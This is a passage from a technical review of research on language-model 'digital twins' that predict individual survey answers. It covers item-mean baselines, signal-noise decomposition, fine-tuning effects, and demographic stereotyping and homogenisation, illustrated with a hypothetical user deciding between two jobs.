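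However, most of the withheld questions were probably closely related to ones the models had seen, because Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the questions at random after removing near-duplicates. For example, someone who has reported renting a flat is unlikely to report paying off a mortgage. Many of the questions also concern circumstances rather than values. Only seven of the withheld questions (3.8%) cover attitudes, values and personality, while 22.4% cover migration and integration. The result shows that a model can fill gaps in a person's survey record, but it is only weak evidence that the model could estimate how much Mara values free time.

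Zhang and Ma tested more directly how much relevance matters by having models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from different parts of the Twin-2K-500 record. A subset of answers related to the traits worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographics alone did worse. But even the better twins did not fully reproduce how much each question contributes to the trait scores in people, so a twin and a person could get the same openness score from answers that were related to each other differently.

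### Better models and more relevant data

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models and different prompts improve individual predictions. Toubia and colleagues tried over a dozen combinations of model, format and prompt, and the accuracies they list range only from 67.88% to 71.92%. Zhang and Ma used more recent models and reached at most 72.0% on the same questions. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data, among others, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

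Some changes have clearly helped. One of Zhang and Ma's models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 experimental effects, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7. That is progress in simulating a population, but a model could achieve it without predicting individuals any better. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that giving the model a person's raw questions and answers worked better than giving it a written summary. One participant's summary turned "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six possible answers, into a statement that she doesn't get annoyed when others take her attention away. With the full record, the raw format raised accuracy for all three models, by as much as 9.8 points. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) examines sorting a person's answers into background, ways of deciding and preferences before giving them to the model.

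Another objection is that the mega-study's new questions were too remote from the data supplied. A person's scores for anxiety and financial literacy may be of little use in predicting whether they would share a particular article. Peng and colleagues investigated this with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For each outcome, they trained it on the full records of up to 650 participants and their actual answers to the new question, then used it to predict other participants' answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29.

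This gives the objection considerable support. Even a method trained on hundreds of people's answers to the same question could not get much from the records, so the language models' weak correlations do not prove that they failed to use good evidence. Their correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 participants, which is respectable for predictions made without any answers to the new question. Their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only about 75 participants. The 0.29 is not a strict upper limit, since a better method or more training data might reveal patterns that XGBoost missed.

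Remoteness explains the error, but it doesn't make the prediction any more useful. A twin with no relevant evidence still gives a definite answer, and usually a stable one. An adviser that has only Mara's restaurant bookings and holiday photos is in much the same position when she asks about the two jobs. If it also has a year of her messages about working hours, it is closer to the twins in the German panel. A developer who tests the adviser on withheld questions about restaurants would learn little about how well it handles questions about her career.

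The withheld questions should therefore differ from the available data about as much as the questions the system will face in use. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tests its method on new people and new products, and accordingly claims only that the method transfers within the pricing task, not to other kinds of survey question. The withheld questions should also be new to the model. Peng and colleagues' twins were strongly influenced by a default option in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one.

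A test can also put time between the answers a model sees and the answers it predicts. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a Dutch panel of 6,276 people. The model gets each person's answers from before 2023 and has to predict that person's answers from 2023 or later. This is closer to the adviser's task than a random division of one survey, because Mara's old messages may describe what she wanted before she had the second job offer.

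## Separating the individual from the average answer

In the mega-study, digital twins were only slightly more accurate than a model with no information about the person. That model had to guess what people typically answer, so its score doesn't show how accurate a predictor could be if it knew the true averages. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee use the true averages as a baseline. They then measure how well the twins predict how each person's answers differ from those averages, since these differences are what set Mara apart from other people.

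### What earlier studies checked

Researchers call a language model that stands in for human participants a surrogate. Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels at which its predictions can match people's answers. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to spread around that average as people's answers do. Individual fidelity further requires each prediction to match the answer of the person it was made for. If Mara, Jonas and Priya answer 85, 27 and 8 to the question about free time, a surrogate that predicts 8, 85 and 27 has the right average and spread but is wrong about all three people.

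Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on surrogates. Of the 52 empirical papers that apply them, 35 checked only item means and 11 checked distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. These include the interview agents of Park and colleagues, the original Twin-2K-500 twins and the twins of 88 online workers. All six averaged a measure of error or agreement, but none compared its score with the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer to each question for everyone.

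The count is somewhat harsh. A study counts as having an individual check only if it calculates a score within each participant, so Kinzinger and Hartmann are among the 11 even though they report correlations across people. The 52 also exclude 16 critical papers, such as Peng and colleagues' mega-study, and Ahn and colleagues say their selection does not represent the whole field. Still, the missing baseline matters most in the six studies that made claims about individuals.

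### Three splits of an answer

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into three parts. The table shows this split for two of the earlier questions. The earlier values for Mara, Jonas and Priya represent their stable views, and adding invented noise to these values gives their answers on one particular day.

| | Answer | Item mean | Deviation | Stable signal | Noise | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
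|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, free time | 85 | 40 | +45 | +40 | +5 | +15 | +25 |
| Mara, job security | 44 | 60 | −16 | −10 | −6 | +15 | −25 |
| Jonas, free time | 27 | 40 | −13 | −5 | −8 | 0 | −5 |
| Jonas, job security | 67 | 60 | +7 | +5 | +2 | 0 | +5 |
| Priya, free time | 8 | 40 | −32 | −35 | +3 | −15 | −20 |
| Priya, job security | 69 | 60 | +9 | +5 | +4 | −15 | +20 |

An answer is the item mean plus a deviation. Mara's 85 on free time is the average of 40 plus 45.

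A deviation is the sum of a stable signal, which would recur if someone asked Mara again a few weeks later, and noise, which would change. Here the signal is +40 and the noise is +5.

The stable signal is the sum of a person signal and a person-by-item signal. The person signal is the average of a person's stable deviations across all questions. Mara's is +15, so she tends to give somewhat higher answers than other people. The person-by-item signal is what remains on each question after subtracting the person signal. For Mara, it is +25 for free time and −25 for job security. The two parts resemble Cronbach's differential elevation and differential accuracy, although Cronbach was dividing up a judge's errors.

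The complete sum for Mara's answer about free time is:

85 = 40 + 15 + 25 + 5

For an adviser, the person-by-item signal matters most, as differential accuracy did in Cronbach's scheme.

In real data, researchers see only the answers. They can calculate the item means and deviations directly, but they need repeated answers to separate the stable signal from the noise. Call a person's deviations on two occasions S + N₁ and S + N₂. If the noise is equally large on both occasions and unrelated to anything else, then:

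correlation between the two deviations = variance of S / (variance of S + variance of N)

This correlation is the stable share of the variance. It is also the highest squared correlation any predictor could reach with people's answers on one occasion, since even a predictor that returned S exactly would miss the noise. Ahn and colleagues use it as their retest ceiling, which avoids the underestimate that people's raw agreement with themselves can give.

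### The baseline beats the models

Ahn and colleagues compared the item-mean baseline with models from earlier studies on four datasets. Two are the mega-study and Twin-2K-500. The third comes from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), for which GPT-3 had predicted four attitudes, including ideology and party identification. The fourth, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social-science experiments. Its developers had fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues tested it on the other 40. They calculated each average from other participants' answers so that the baseline didn't use the participant's own.

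| Data | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Squared correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its exact definition differs between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The baseline scores highest in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On Twin-2K-500, it reaches 92.6% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, and the twins reach 89.0%.

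The baseline also does better on correlation across questions, the measure on which uninformed predictions scored high in the earlier example with Mara, Jonas and Priya. In the mega-study, participants' own answers had an average correlation of 0.35 with their twins' predictions and 0.42 with other people's average answers.

For the last column of the table, Ahn and colleagues remove the averages. They subtract the item mean from both the answers and the predictions, correlate the two sets of deviations across all pairs of person and question, and square the correlation. This gives 5.3%, so even after ideal rescaling, the twins' predicted deviations would reduce the baseline's squared error by only that much.

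Cautious predictions that stay close to the average can't explain such low figures, because shrinking every predicted deviation from the average by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. If a twin predicted 48 for Mara, 38 for Jonas and 34 for Priya on free time, its squared correlation with their answers in the table would be 0.998. But its prediction for Mara would be 37 points too low, and an adviser that used it would recommend the better-paid job.

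### Reassigning the predictions

The twins do use some information about the person: on average, predictions made for a participant fit that participant better than predictions made for someone else. Ahn and colleagues tested this by shuffling the mega-study predictions 10,000 times, so that each participant received the predictions meant for someone else in the same study. With the right people, the squared correlation was 4.44%. After shuffling, it averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%.

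The shuffle test can't show what kind of information the twins use, because it separates the predictions from a person's age, income and politics as well as from their individual record. System C, which returned about 25 for finance consultants and about 70 for parents in part-time jobs, would pass the test if those stereotypes were partly accurate. A stricter test would swap predictions only between people with the same demographic details. System C would score the same before and after the swap, while a system that had learned something about Mara herself would do worse afterwards.

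In another comparison by Ahn and colleagues, the model received only the participants' demographic details. Its squared correlation was 2.19%, about half the 4.44% it reached with the full record. The stricter test might therefore show that much of the small individual signal comes from group membership.

Shuffling also shows why average results are weak evidence about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly reassigning a surrogate's answers across people leaves its distribution of answers and the average effect of an experiment unchanged. They reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 and measured how well the digital twins' answers predicted which people in the same experimental condition would answer higher than others. The correlation was below 0.10 in 10 of the 12 experiments, with a median of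 0.028 across all 12.

Their clearest example is an experiment on framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced the effect, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 in people, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003. In another experiment, the twins showed practically no average effect, while people showed a small one, but the correlation was the highest of all, at 0.26. These results come from the same participants as Twin-2K-500, so they are not an independent replication. Wang and colleagues also note that many of the tasks have no obvious connection with the information in the twins' profiles.

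### How much of the deviation is stable

Even a good twin would have a low squared correlation if people's deviations from the average answer were mostly noise. Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to check this directly because its participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions, all with ordered answer scales, and found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable, which is the most the twins could explain. The twins explained 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum.

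The next table divides this variance into parts and shows how much of each stable part two predictors recover. The first is GPT-4.1-mini, given the person's record. The second is the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model did not see.

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
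| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The person-by-item signal has about 8.5 times the variance of the person signal, but the model predicts it worst. The model is better at predicting who gives high answers in general.

The earlier answer recovers only 58% of the person-by-item signal because it contains noise too. It is also hard to match, since no other information is likely to be as useful as an answer to the same question. The 58% shows that a large part of the signal can be predicted, but a better model might not be able to predict it from the rest of the person's record, and nobody has an earlier answer from Mara about these two jobs.

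Participants who remembered and repeated their first answers would make their views look more stable than they are. Someone who misread a question the same way both times would also add to the person-by-item signal, even though the mistake doesn't reflect their values. A change of mind within the four weeks would count as noise. The first two effects make the ceiling too high, and the third makes it too low for a system that could follow such changes. None of them seems large enough to explain why the model recovers only a tenth of the signal.

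The mega-study asked each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume the same 61.2% stable share as in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the mega-study's twins recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal, but this estimate is less secure. If only 30% of the variance in the mega-study's deviations were stable, the same predictions would have recovered about 26% of the signal, and if 70% were stable, below 8%. The mega-study's new questions may well have produced less stable answers than established ones, in which case the twins recovered somewhat more than 9.0%.

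### Richer records, other models and fine-tuning

Giving the model more information about a person helps. In the mega-study, with GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, the squared correlation rose from 0.10% with no personal information to 2.19% with demographic details and 4.44% with the full record. A summary of the person's psychological scores reached 2.50%, hardly more than demographic details alone. The other models tested with the full record (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) scored between 2.19% and 3.44%. The untuned variants for Twin-2K-500 ranged from 3.87% to 6.21%. Ahn and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026 as surrogates.

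Developers can also fine-tune a model on people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and then tested it on the mega-study's new questions. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on answers from 500 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. Ahn and colleagues later compared each tuned model with its untuned version on the same people and questions. The last row of the table gives the recovered signal in percentage points of the variance in deviations.

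| | Mega-study, untuned | Mega-study, fine-tuned | Twin-2K-500, untuned | Twin-2K-500, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, relative to people's | 63% | 93% | 58% | 72% |
| Correlation with people's item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |

In both cases, fine-tuning brought the spread of predictions closer to that of people's answers but made them less accurate about which person would give which answer. A developer who measured only spread, the benchmark Peng and colleagues proposed, would have considered the mega-study's fine-tuned model a clear improvement. The ANES predictions would also have scored well on this benchmark, since their spread was 99% of people's for the median question, but they did worse than the baseline.

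In SocSci210, one version of the fine-tuned model had a squared correlation of 7.57% on the 170 training studies but only 0.73% on the 40 new ones, compared with 1.50% and 1.77% for an untuned GPT-4o-mini. This suggests one reason why fine-tuning can disappoint. The training apparently taught the model a lot about how people answered those particular studies but nothing that helped it tell people apart in new ones. A second version, trained with a different method, fell less sharply, from 3.65% to 1.83%.

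This evidence covers only a few fine-tuned models, so it doesn't rule out fine-tuning in general. Toubia and colleagues describe their model as only lightly fine-tuned, and Peng and colleagues report that theirs followed instructions less well after the training, which alone could have damaged its predictions. In the mega-study, the average gap between the model's item means and people's rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points at temperature 0, but rose much less for two variants at a higher temperature. Fine-tuning might work considerably better on many people's answers to the kind of question the system will later face.

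### What the baseline knows that the model does not

The comparison of accuracies has a weakness because the baseline uses other people's answers to the question being tested, which the model can't access. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* left out such baselines for that reason. An adviser facing a new question about two particular jobs has no survey of that question either, so the item-mean baseline couldn't replace the adviser.

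The model can therefore do worse than the baseline because it misjudges Mara or because it misjudges what people in general would say. The average gap of 8.6 points in the mega-study shows that the second kind of error is substantial. A model could in principle predict perfectly how far each person deviates from the average and still do worse than the baseline because its averages were wrong.

The squared correlation of deviations largely answers this objection. In the main analysis, Ahn and colleagues subtract people's item means from the model's predictions, so errors in the model's averages can still lower its score. Subtracting the model's own item means instead removes these errors and raises the mega-study figure from 4.44% to 5.70%, which is still less than a tenth of the estimated ceiling. The models therefore distinguish people poorly even when their averages are corrected, though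 wrong averages may explain why they lose to the baseline.

The baseline is still a fair test of what an accuracy score proves. An accuracy of 72.7% doesn't prove that a system understands its users when predicting the same answer for everyone scores 75.6%, whether or not a developer could have known the averages in advance. Ahn and colleagues could have made the baseline stronger for most of these scores by predicting the median answer, which minimises the average absolute error.

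### Some questions are much easier than others

Recovery also varied widely between questions, which the figure of one tenth doesn't show. Ten of the 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 asked whether participants supported particular policies. On these, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of person-by-item signal out of 55.7, or roughly a quarter. Another ten asked participants to estimate how many other people supported the same policies, and on these the model recovered 1.5 points out of 33.9. On the remaining 29 questions, which were outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 points out of 49.7, less than 1%.

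This matters for inferring preferences because the ten policy questions are closer to questions about values than most of the others, many of which come from experiments on errors of judgement. Someone's stable reaction to a probability puzzle is hard to predict from a questionnaire, and an adviser seldom needs to predict it. For preferences, a quarter may be a better estimate than a tenth.

However, support for a policy is unusually easy to predict, because the participants' records include their political party and ideology. In the ANES data, the model also did best on ideology and party identification, with squared correlations of 21.4% and 18.8%, compared with 0.05% for patriotism. An ordinary profile has no similar label for Mara's preference for free time over salary. Unless she has talked about her working hours, an adviser's task is probably closer to predicting patriotism than party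 identification.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's German panel fits this explanation, since most of the withheld questions were probably closely related to ones the model had seen. Squaring their best correlation across people gives about 35%, far above anything in Ahn and colleagues' data, although the two calculations are not identical.

### Missing evidence or unused evidence

The model may miss most of the person-by-item signal because the person's record lacks it, or because the model fails to use what the record contains. Ahn and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these explanations by comparing question types, since policy questions could be easier for either reason.

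A ridge regression by Ahn and colleagues provides some evidence. Ridge regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of many variables and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they trained it on the records and answers of some participants, then used only the records of other participants to predict their deviations. It reached a squared correlation of 9.00% in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language model.

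By this rough estimate, noise accounts for about 39% of the variance in people's deviations in Twin-2K-500. The ridge regression can predict about 15% from the records, and the language model predicts about a third as much. The remaining 46% is stable, but the regression can't predict it from the records. The records may lack the necessary information, or using it may require a more flexible method or more participants.

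The gap between 5% and 15% is not due only to neglect by the model, because the regression learned from other participants' answers which details of a record matter for each question. A language model has to work this out from general knowledge, and it may be far from obvious that, say, a particular answer about saving money predicts support for a particular policy. Although the records contain this evidence, a reader without the other participants' answers might reasonably miss it.

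*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found a similar pattern with much shorter profiles. For 14,000 European Social Survey participants from 28 countries, the researchers gave two models a description of each person's background and personal values, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the person's own. They also used the human data to estimate the average answer for people with each profile.

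The profiles explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers. A predictor that used them as well as Suchecki and Florès's statistical estimate would therefore have reached a correlation of only 0.44 with individuals' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.28 and GPT-5-mini reached 0.26, which correspond to about 8% and 7% of the variance. The models didn't use all the evidence in the profiles, but most of the variance they missed was either noise or due to things the profiles left out.

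Their results also show that such models give different answers for different profiles, not one average for everybody. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer for the person's profile, about twice as closely as with the person's own answer. The profile produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models exaggerated the differences between profiles and barely distinguished between people with the same profile. Running the same prompt again produced only 12% as much variation as people with similar profiles show, and random differences between runs contain no information about Mara.

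A developer's next step depends on whether the evidence is missing or unused. If it is missing, the adviser has to ask Mara for her preference, because a better model or more fine-tuning will not supply it. If the evidence is there but unused, the developer needs to change how the system uses it. A tester can tell which is the case by adding a plain statement of her preference to the record and running the question again. An estimate that moves close to 80 suggests that the earlier record lacked clear evidence, while one that stays near 40 shows that the adviser would have ignored clear evidence even if the record had contained it.

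## Experiments with demographic profiles and stereotyped cues

In Suchecki and Florès's study, the models' answers were closer to the profile than to the person. Other researchers have told a model the user's group, withheld it or only hinted at it, then checked whether the model's answers moved towards the person or towards the group.

### A value survey with and without profiles

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested seven language models on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and attitudes. They drew 1,000 respondents at random and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. The models answered the questions under three conditions:

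- With no profile, the model had no information about the respondent.
- With a profile, it had a list of demographic details, including age, education, occupation, continent and social class.
- In the dialogue condition, it had a conversation about career or investment advice instead of the list.

For each respondent, Zhong and colleagues correlated the model's answers with the respondent's own across the 55 questions. They call the average of these correlations alignment. The table also shows the homogenisation rate, the percentage of respondents for whom the model's answers were closer than their own to the centre of their demographic group. The dialogue figures are averages for the two topics.

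| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Alignment, dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
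| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models, with the largest gains for those that scored lowest without one. However, correlations across questions mainly depend on how well a model predicts people's typical answers. All five models ended up between 0.605 and 0.617, whatever their starting scores. That may be roughly the score a model can get by giving typical answers, but the study has no item-mean baseline to confirm this.

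Qwen2.5 72B had the best alignment and also the highest homogenisation rate. But the two don't always rise together. Profiles made Qwen2.5 7B's alignment worse, and its homogenisation rate was still 69.4%.

### How the homogenisation rate works

The centre of a group is the median human answer to each question within that group. Suppose the medians for finance consultants are 25 for free time over salary and 60 for job security over interesting work. Mara's own answers are 80 and 50, so she is about 56 points from the centre (the square root of 55² + 10²). If a model predicts 35 and 60 for her, that is only 10 points from the centre, and she counts as homogenised.

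Mara would also count as homogenised if the model predicted 70 and 50. That prediction would be very accurate, but it is about 46 points from the group's centre, closer than Mara is. The rate compares the prediction's distance from the centre with the person's, and doesn't measure the distance between the prediction and the person.

Zhong and colleagues compare the rate with a human baseline of about 50%, which they calculated by replacing the model's answers with those of another person from the same group. Two people chosen at random from a group are equally likely to be the one closer to the centre, so this method would give about 50% for any survey.

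They then used a permutation test to check whether the pull towards the centre depended on the respondents' actual groups. The test leaves the answers unchanged but shuffles the group labels, so Mara might be labelled a teacher. They recalculated the rate after each of 10,000 shuffles and treated the real rate as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. They ran the test separately for six demographic attributes. The real rate was significant for all six in five models, for three in Qwen2.5 7B and for one in Llama 3.1 8B.

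This is good evidence that group membership affects the answers. It doesn't show how much of an 83% rate comes from the group, because a system that gave everyone the population's typical answers would probably have a high rate with both real and shuffled labels. It also doesn't prove Zhong and colleagues' stronger claim that the gains in alignment come from pulling people towards their group.

### Stable answers with a strong pull towards the group

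A tester who only repeated the prompt would have found GPT-5.1 very stable. When Zhong and colleagues ran it five times on the same 25 respondents with the same profiles, its average alignment stayed between 0.654 and 0.663 (standard deviation 0.0043). Yet its homogenisation rate in the full sample was 80.8%. The standard deviation is for an average over many answers, so individual answers may have varied more.

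Zhong and colleagues also compared each respondent's answers in the profile and dialogue conditions. They divided the difference between the two sets by the difference between sets from randomly paired respondents, so a ratio of 1 means the two formats agree no better than chance. QwQ 32B was the most consistent, with ratios of 0.78 for career conversations and 0.72 for investment ones, and had the strongest result in the permutation test. They conclude that consistency between formats is necessary but not sufficient for good personalisation.

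Llama 3.1 8B was among the least consistent models, with ratios of 0.996 and 0.975. For example, it had to estimate how much confidence one respondent, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia, had in elections. Given his profile, it chose the third of four options. Given either dialogue, it chose the first, "a great deal", although its explanation after the investment dialogue gave his answer as "None at all". A consistency test would rightly fail this model, but it had the lowest homogenisation rate of the seven models.

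### What an ideal predictor would score

If an adviser knows only that Mara is a finance consultant, the shrinkage formula gives the average for finance consultants. An ideal predictor with only this cue would therefore return the same average for every finance consultant. Since that average lies at or near the group's centre, almost all the consultants would count as homogenised.

The rate would stay above 50% even if the adviser knew more about each person. Let T be someone's true value and E the adviser's estimate, both measured from the group's centre. The estimate is closer to the centre when E² is less than T², which happens when T − E and T + E have the same sign. If values and noise follow normal distributions, then for one question:

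homogenisation rate = 1/2 + arcsin(√((1 − w)/(1 + 3w)))/π

Here w is the weight that the adviser correctly gives to its cues. With the earlier example's weights, the rates are:

| Independent cues | w | Homogenisation rate of an ideal adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 65% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 58% |

The rates rise with the number of questions because the differences in distance add up. If people's deviations on 55 questions were unrelated to each other, an ideal adviser with sixteen cues for every question would still homogenise about 96% of people. Real answers are related, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 50%.

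The models in the profile condition had only demographic details to go on, so a rate of 83% doesn't show that they stereotyped more than they had to. Random errors can also lower a model's rate by pushing its answers away from the centre. That may be why Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest alignment of the seven models when given a profile, had a rate of only 28%.

### Forced and avoidable stereotyping

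Some stereotyping is unavoidable, because a system that has to answer and knows only the user's group can do no better than the group's average. Stereotyping is avoidable when the system exaggerates the differences between groups, is wrong about a group, or keeps giving the group's answer after learning something about the person.

Forced stereotyping can be the best guess available and still be inaccurate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier in which details such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. On such a task, even an ideal predictor given only these details would correlate with individual judgements at no more than about 0.32. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) similarly argues that a group's average is much easier to predict than an individual's answer.

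A tester can detect exaggeration by dividing the distances between groups in the model's answers by the distances in people's answers. A system that returned accurate group averages would have a ratio of about 1. In Zhong and colleagues' profile condition, the ratio was between 1.40 and 1.77 for DeepSeek-V3, QwQ and the two Qwen2.5 models, but 0.95 for GPT-5.1. The homogenisation rate does not reveal this difference, since it was about 80% for both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3 exaggerated the differences between groups by about 40%, whereas GPT-5.1's pull towards the centre may be mostly forced.

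In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found larger exaggerations. They gave four models people's demographic details and compared the models' answers with those in an American survey and the World Values Survey. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because even an ideal predictor's answers vary only with the information it has. But the models also made the gaps between groups two to four times as large as they really are, which would not happen if they predicted each group's average accurately.

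The answer format could explain some of this. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes to a question. A system that must give the most likely answer will return yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Chen and colleagues also used prompts that ask for a probability for each answer, which avoid this problem.

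Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a table of the most common answers among real people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of baseline. On the American survey, the models at best tied with the table. The table has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, as the item-mean baseline did. Still, some of the models' errors were avoidable, because the same demographic details supported better guesses. Larger models did no better in this comparison.

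Models understate some group differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared four models' estimates of how acceptable everyday behaviour is in 90 societies with people's average ratings. The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the ratings did. The models were also only weakly able to identify which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. An adviser could therefore overstate the effect of Mara's job and understate the effect of her country.

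### When the prompt already states the person's view

The clearest sign of avoidable stereotyping is a group label that changes the answer when the system already knows what the person thinks. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested this with incongruous personas, which combine a group with a view that is less common in it, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common in the American survey data that Liu and colleagues used, where 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most closely associated with the other side.

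Seven models wrote statements from the point of view of such a persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the view in the prompt or the opposite one. GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table shows the percentage of statements that supported the view in the prompt.

| Subject | View alone | View with a matching group | View with a clashing group |
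|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models scored 9.7 percentage points lower when the named group clashed with the stated view than when it matched. Compared with giving the view alone, naming a matching group hardly changed the score, while naming a clashing group lowered it by 5.7 to 15.7 points. The task didn't require any knowledge of the group, so the label could only be a distraction.

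These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may well follow such prompts more faithfully. GPT-3.5 already scored 98.6% on gender with clashing groups, though only 83.5% on politics. The models also had to write statements rather than estimate what a real person wants. A tester could still use the design on an adviser by giving it Mara's stated preference for free time, with and without her job title, and checking whether the title lowers its estimate of how much she values free time.

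### Groups as outsiders describe them

A model can also misrepresent a group because it draws on outsiders' descriptions of that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others tried to answer as a member of a group they didn't belong to.

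For several groups, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked to describe a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the training text, in which an author's identity is rarely stated and mentions of a group often come from outsiders. The effect did not appear when people and models judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote text more positively.

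The models' answers also varied less within a group than people's did. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of five possible positions. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 didn't restore the missing variety and made some of the text nonsense. Replacing demographic labels with names associated with each group often brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, but helped less for White men and women.

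Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. That explanation is doubtful, because the usual objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. A model that minimized it perfectly would reproduce the variety in that text. Later training on human feedback probably contributes, since Liu and colleagues found that it can sharply reduce the variety of a model's statements. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a model without this kind of safety training also gave flattened answers.

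For an adviser, a false picture of the group is a more serious fault than a narrow range of guesses, which shrinkage can justify. If the adviser's idea of a finance consultant comes mainly from people who have never been one, its guesses will be centred on the wrong value.

### A conversation instead of a profile

In Zhong and colleagues' dialogue condition, the homogenisation rate fell for all seven models, from an average of 66.2% to 43.8%. They suggest that a short list of labels prompts a model to retrieve a group stereotype, while a conversation presents the same details alongside other evidence about the individual.

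GPT-5 wrote the user's side of the conversations from the respondent's demographic profile, so any other distinctive details were invented. An ideal predictor would have learned nothing about the real respondent's values from them. But all five models that had gained from the profile did worse with the dialogue. GPT-5.1's alignment fell from 0.613 to 0.557, below its score with no information at all. Its answers became less like the group's but no closer to the respondent's.

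Longer conversations affected the models differently. For career advice, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more gradually, while Qwen2.5 72B's was still 72.9% after five turns. The user's text grew from 25 to 172 words on average, but 71% of the demographic keywords were already in the first turn. The number of keywords therefore doesn't explain the fall, although other effects of a longer conversation might.

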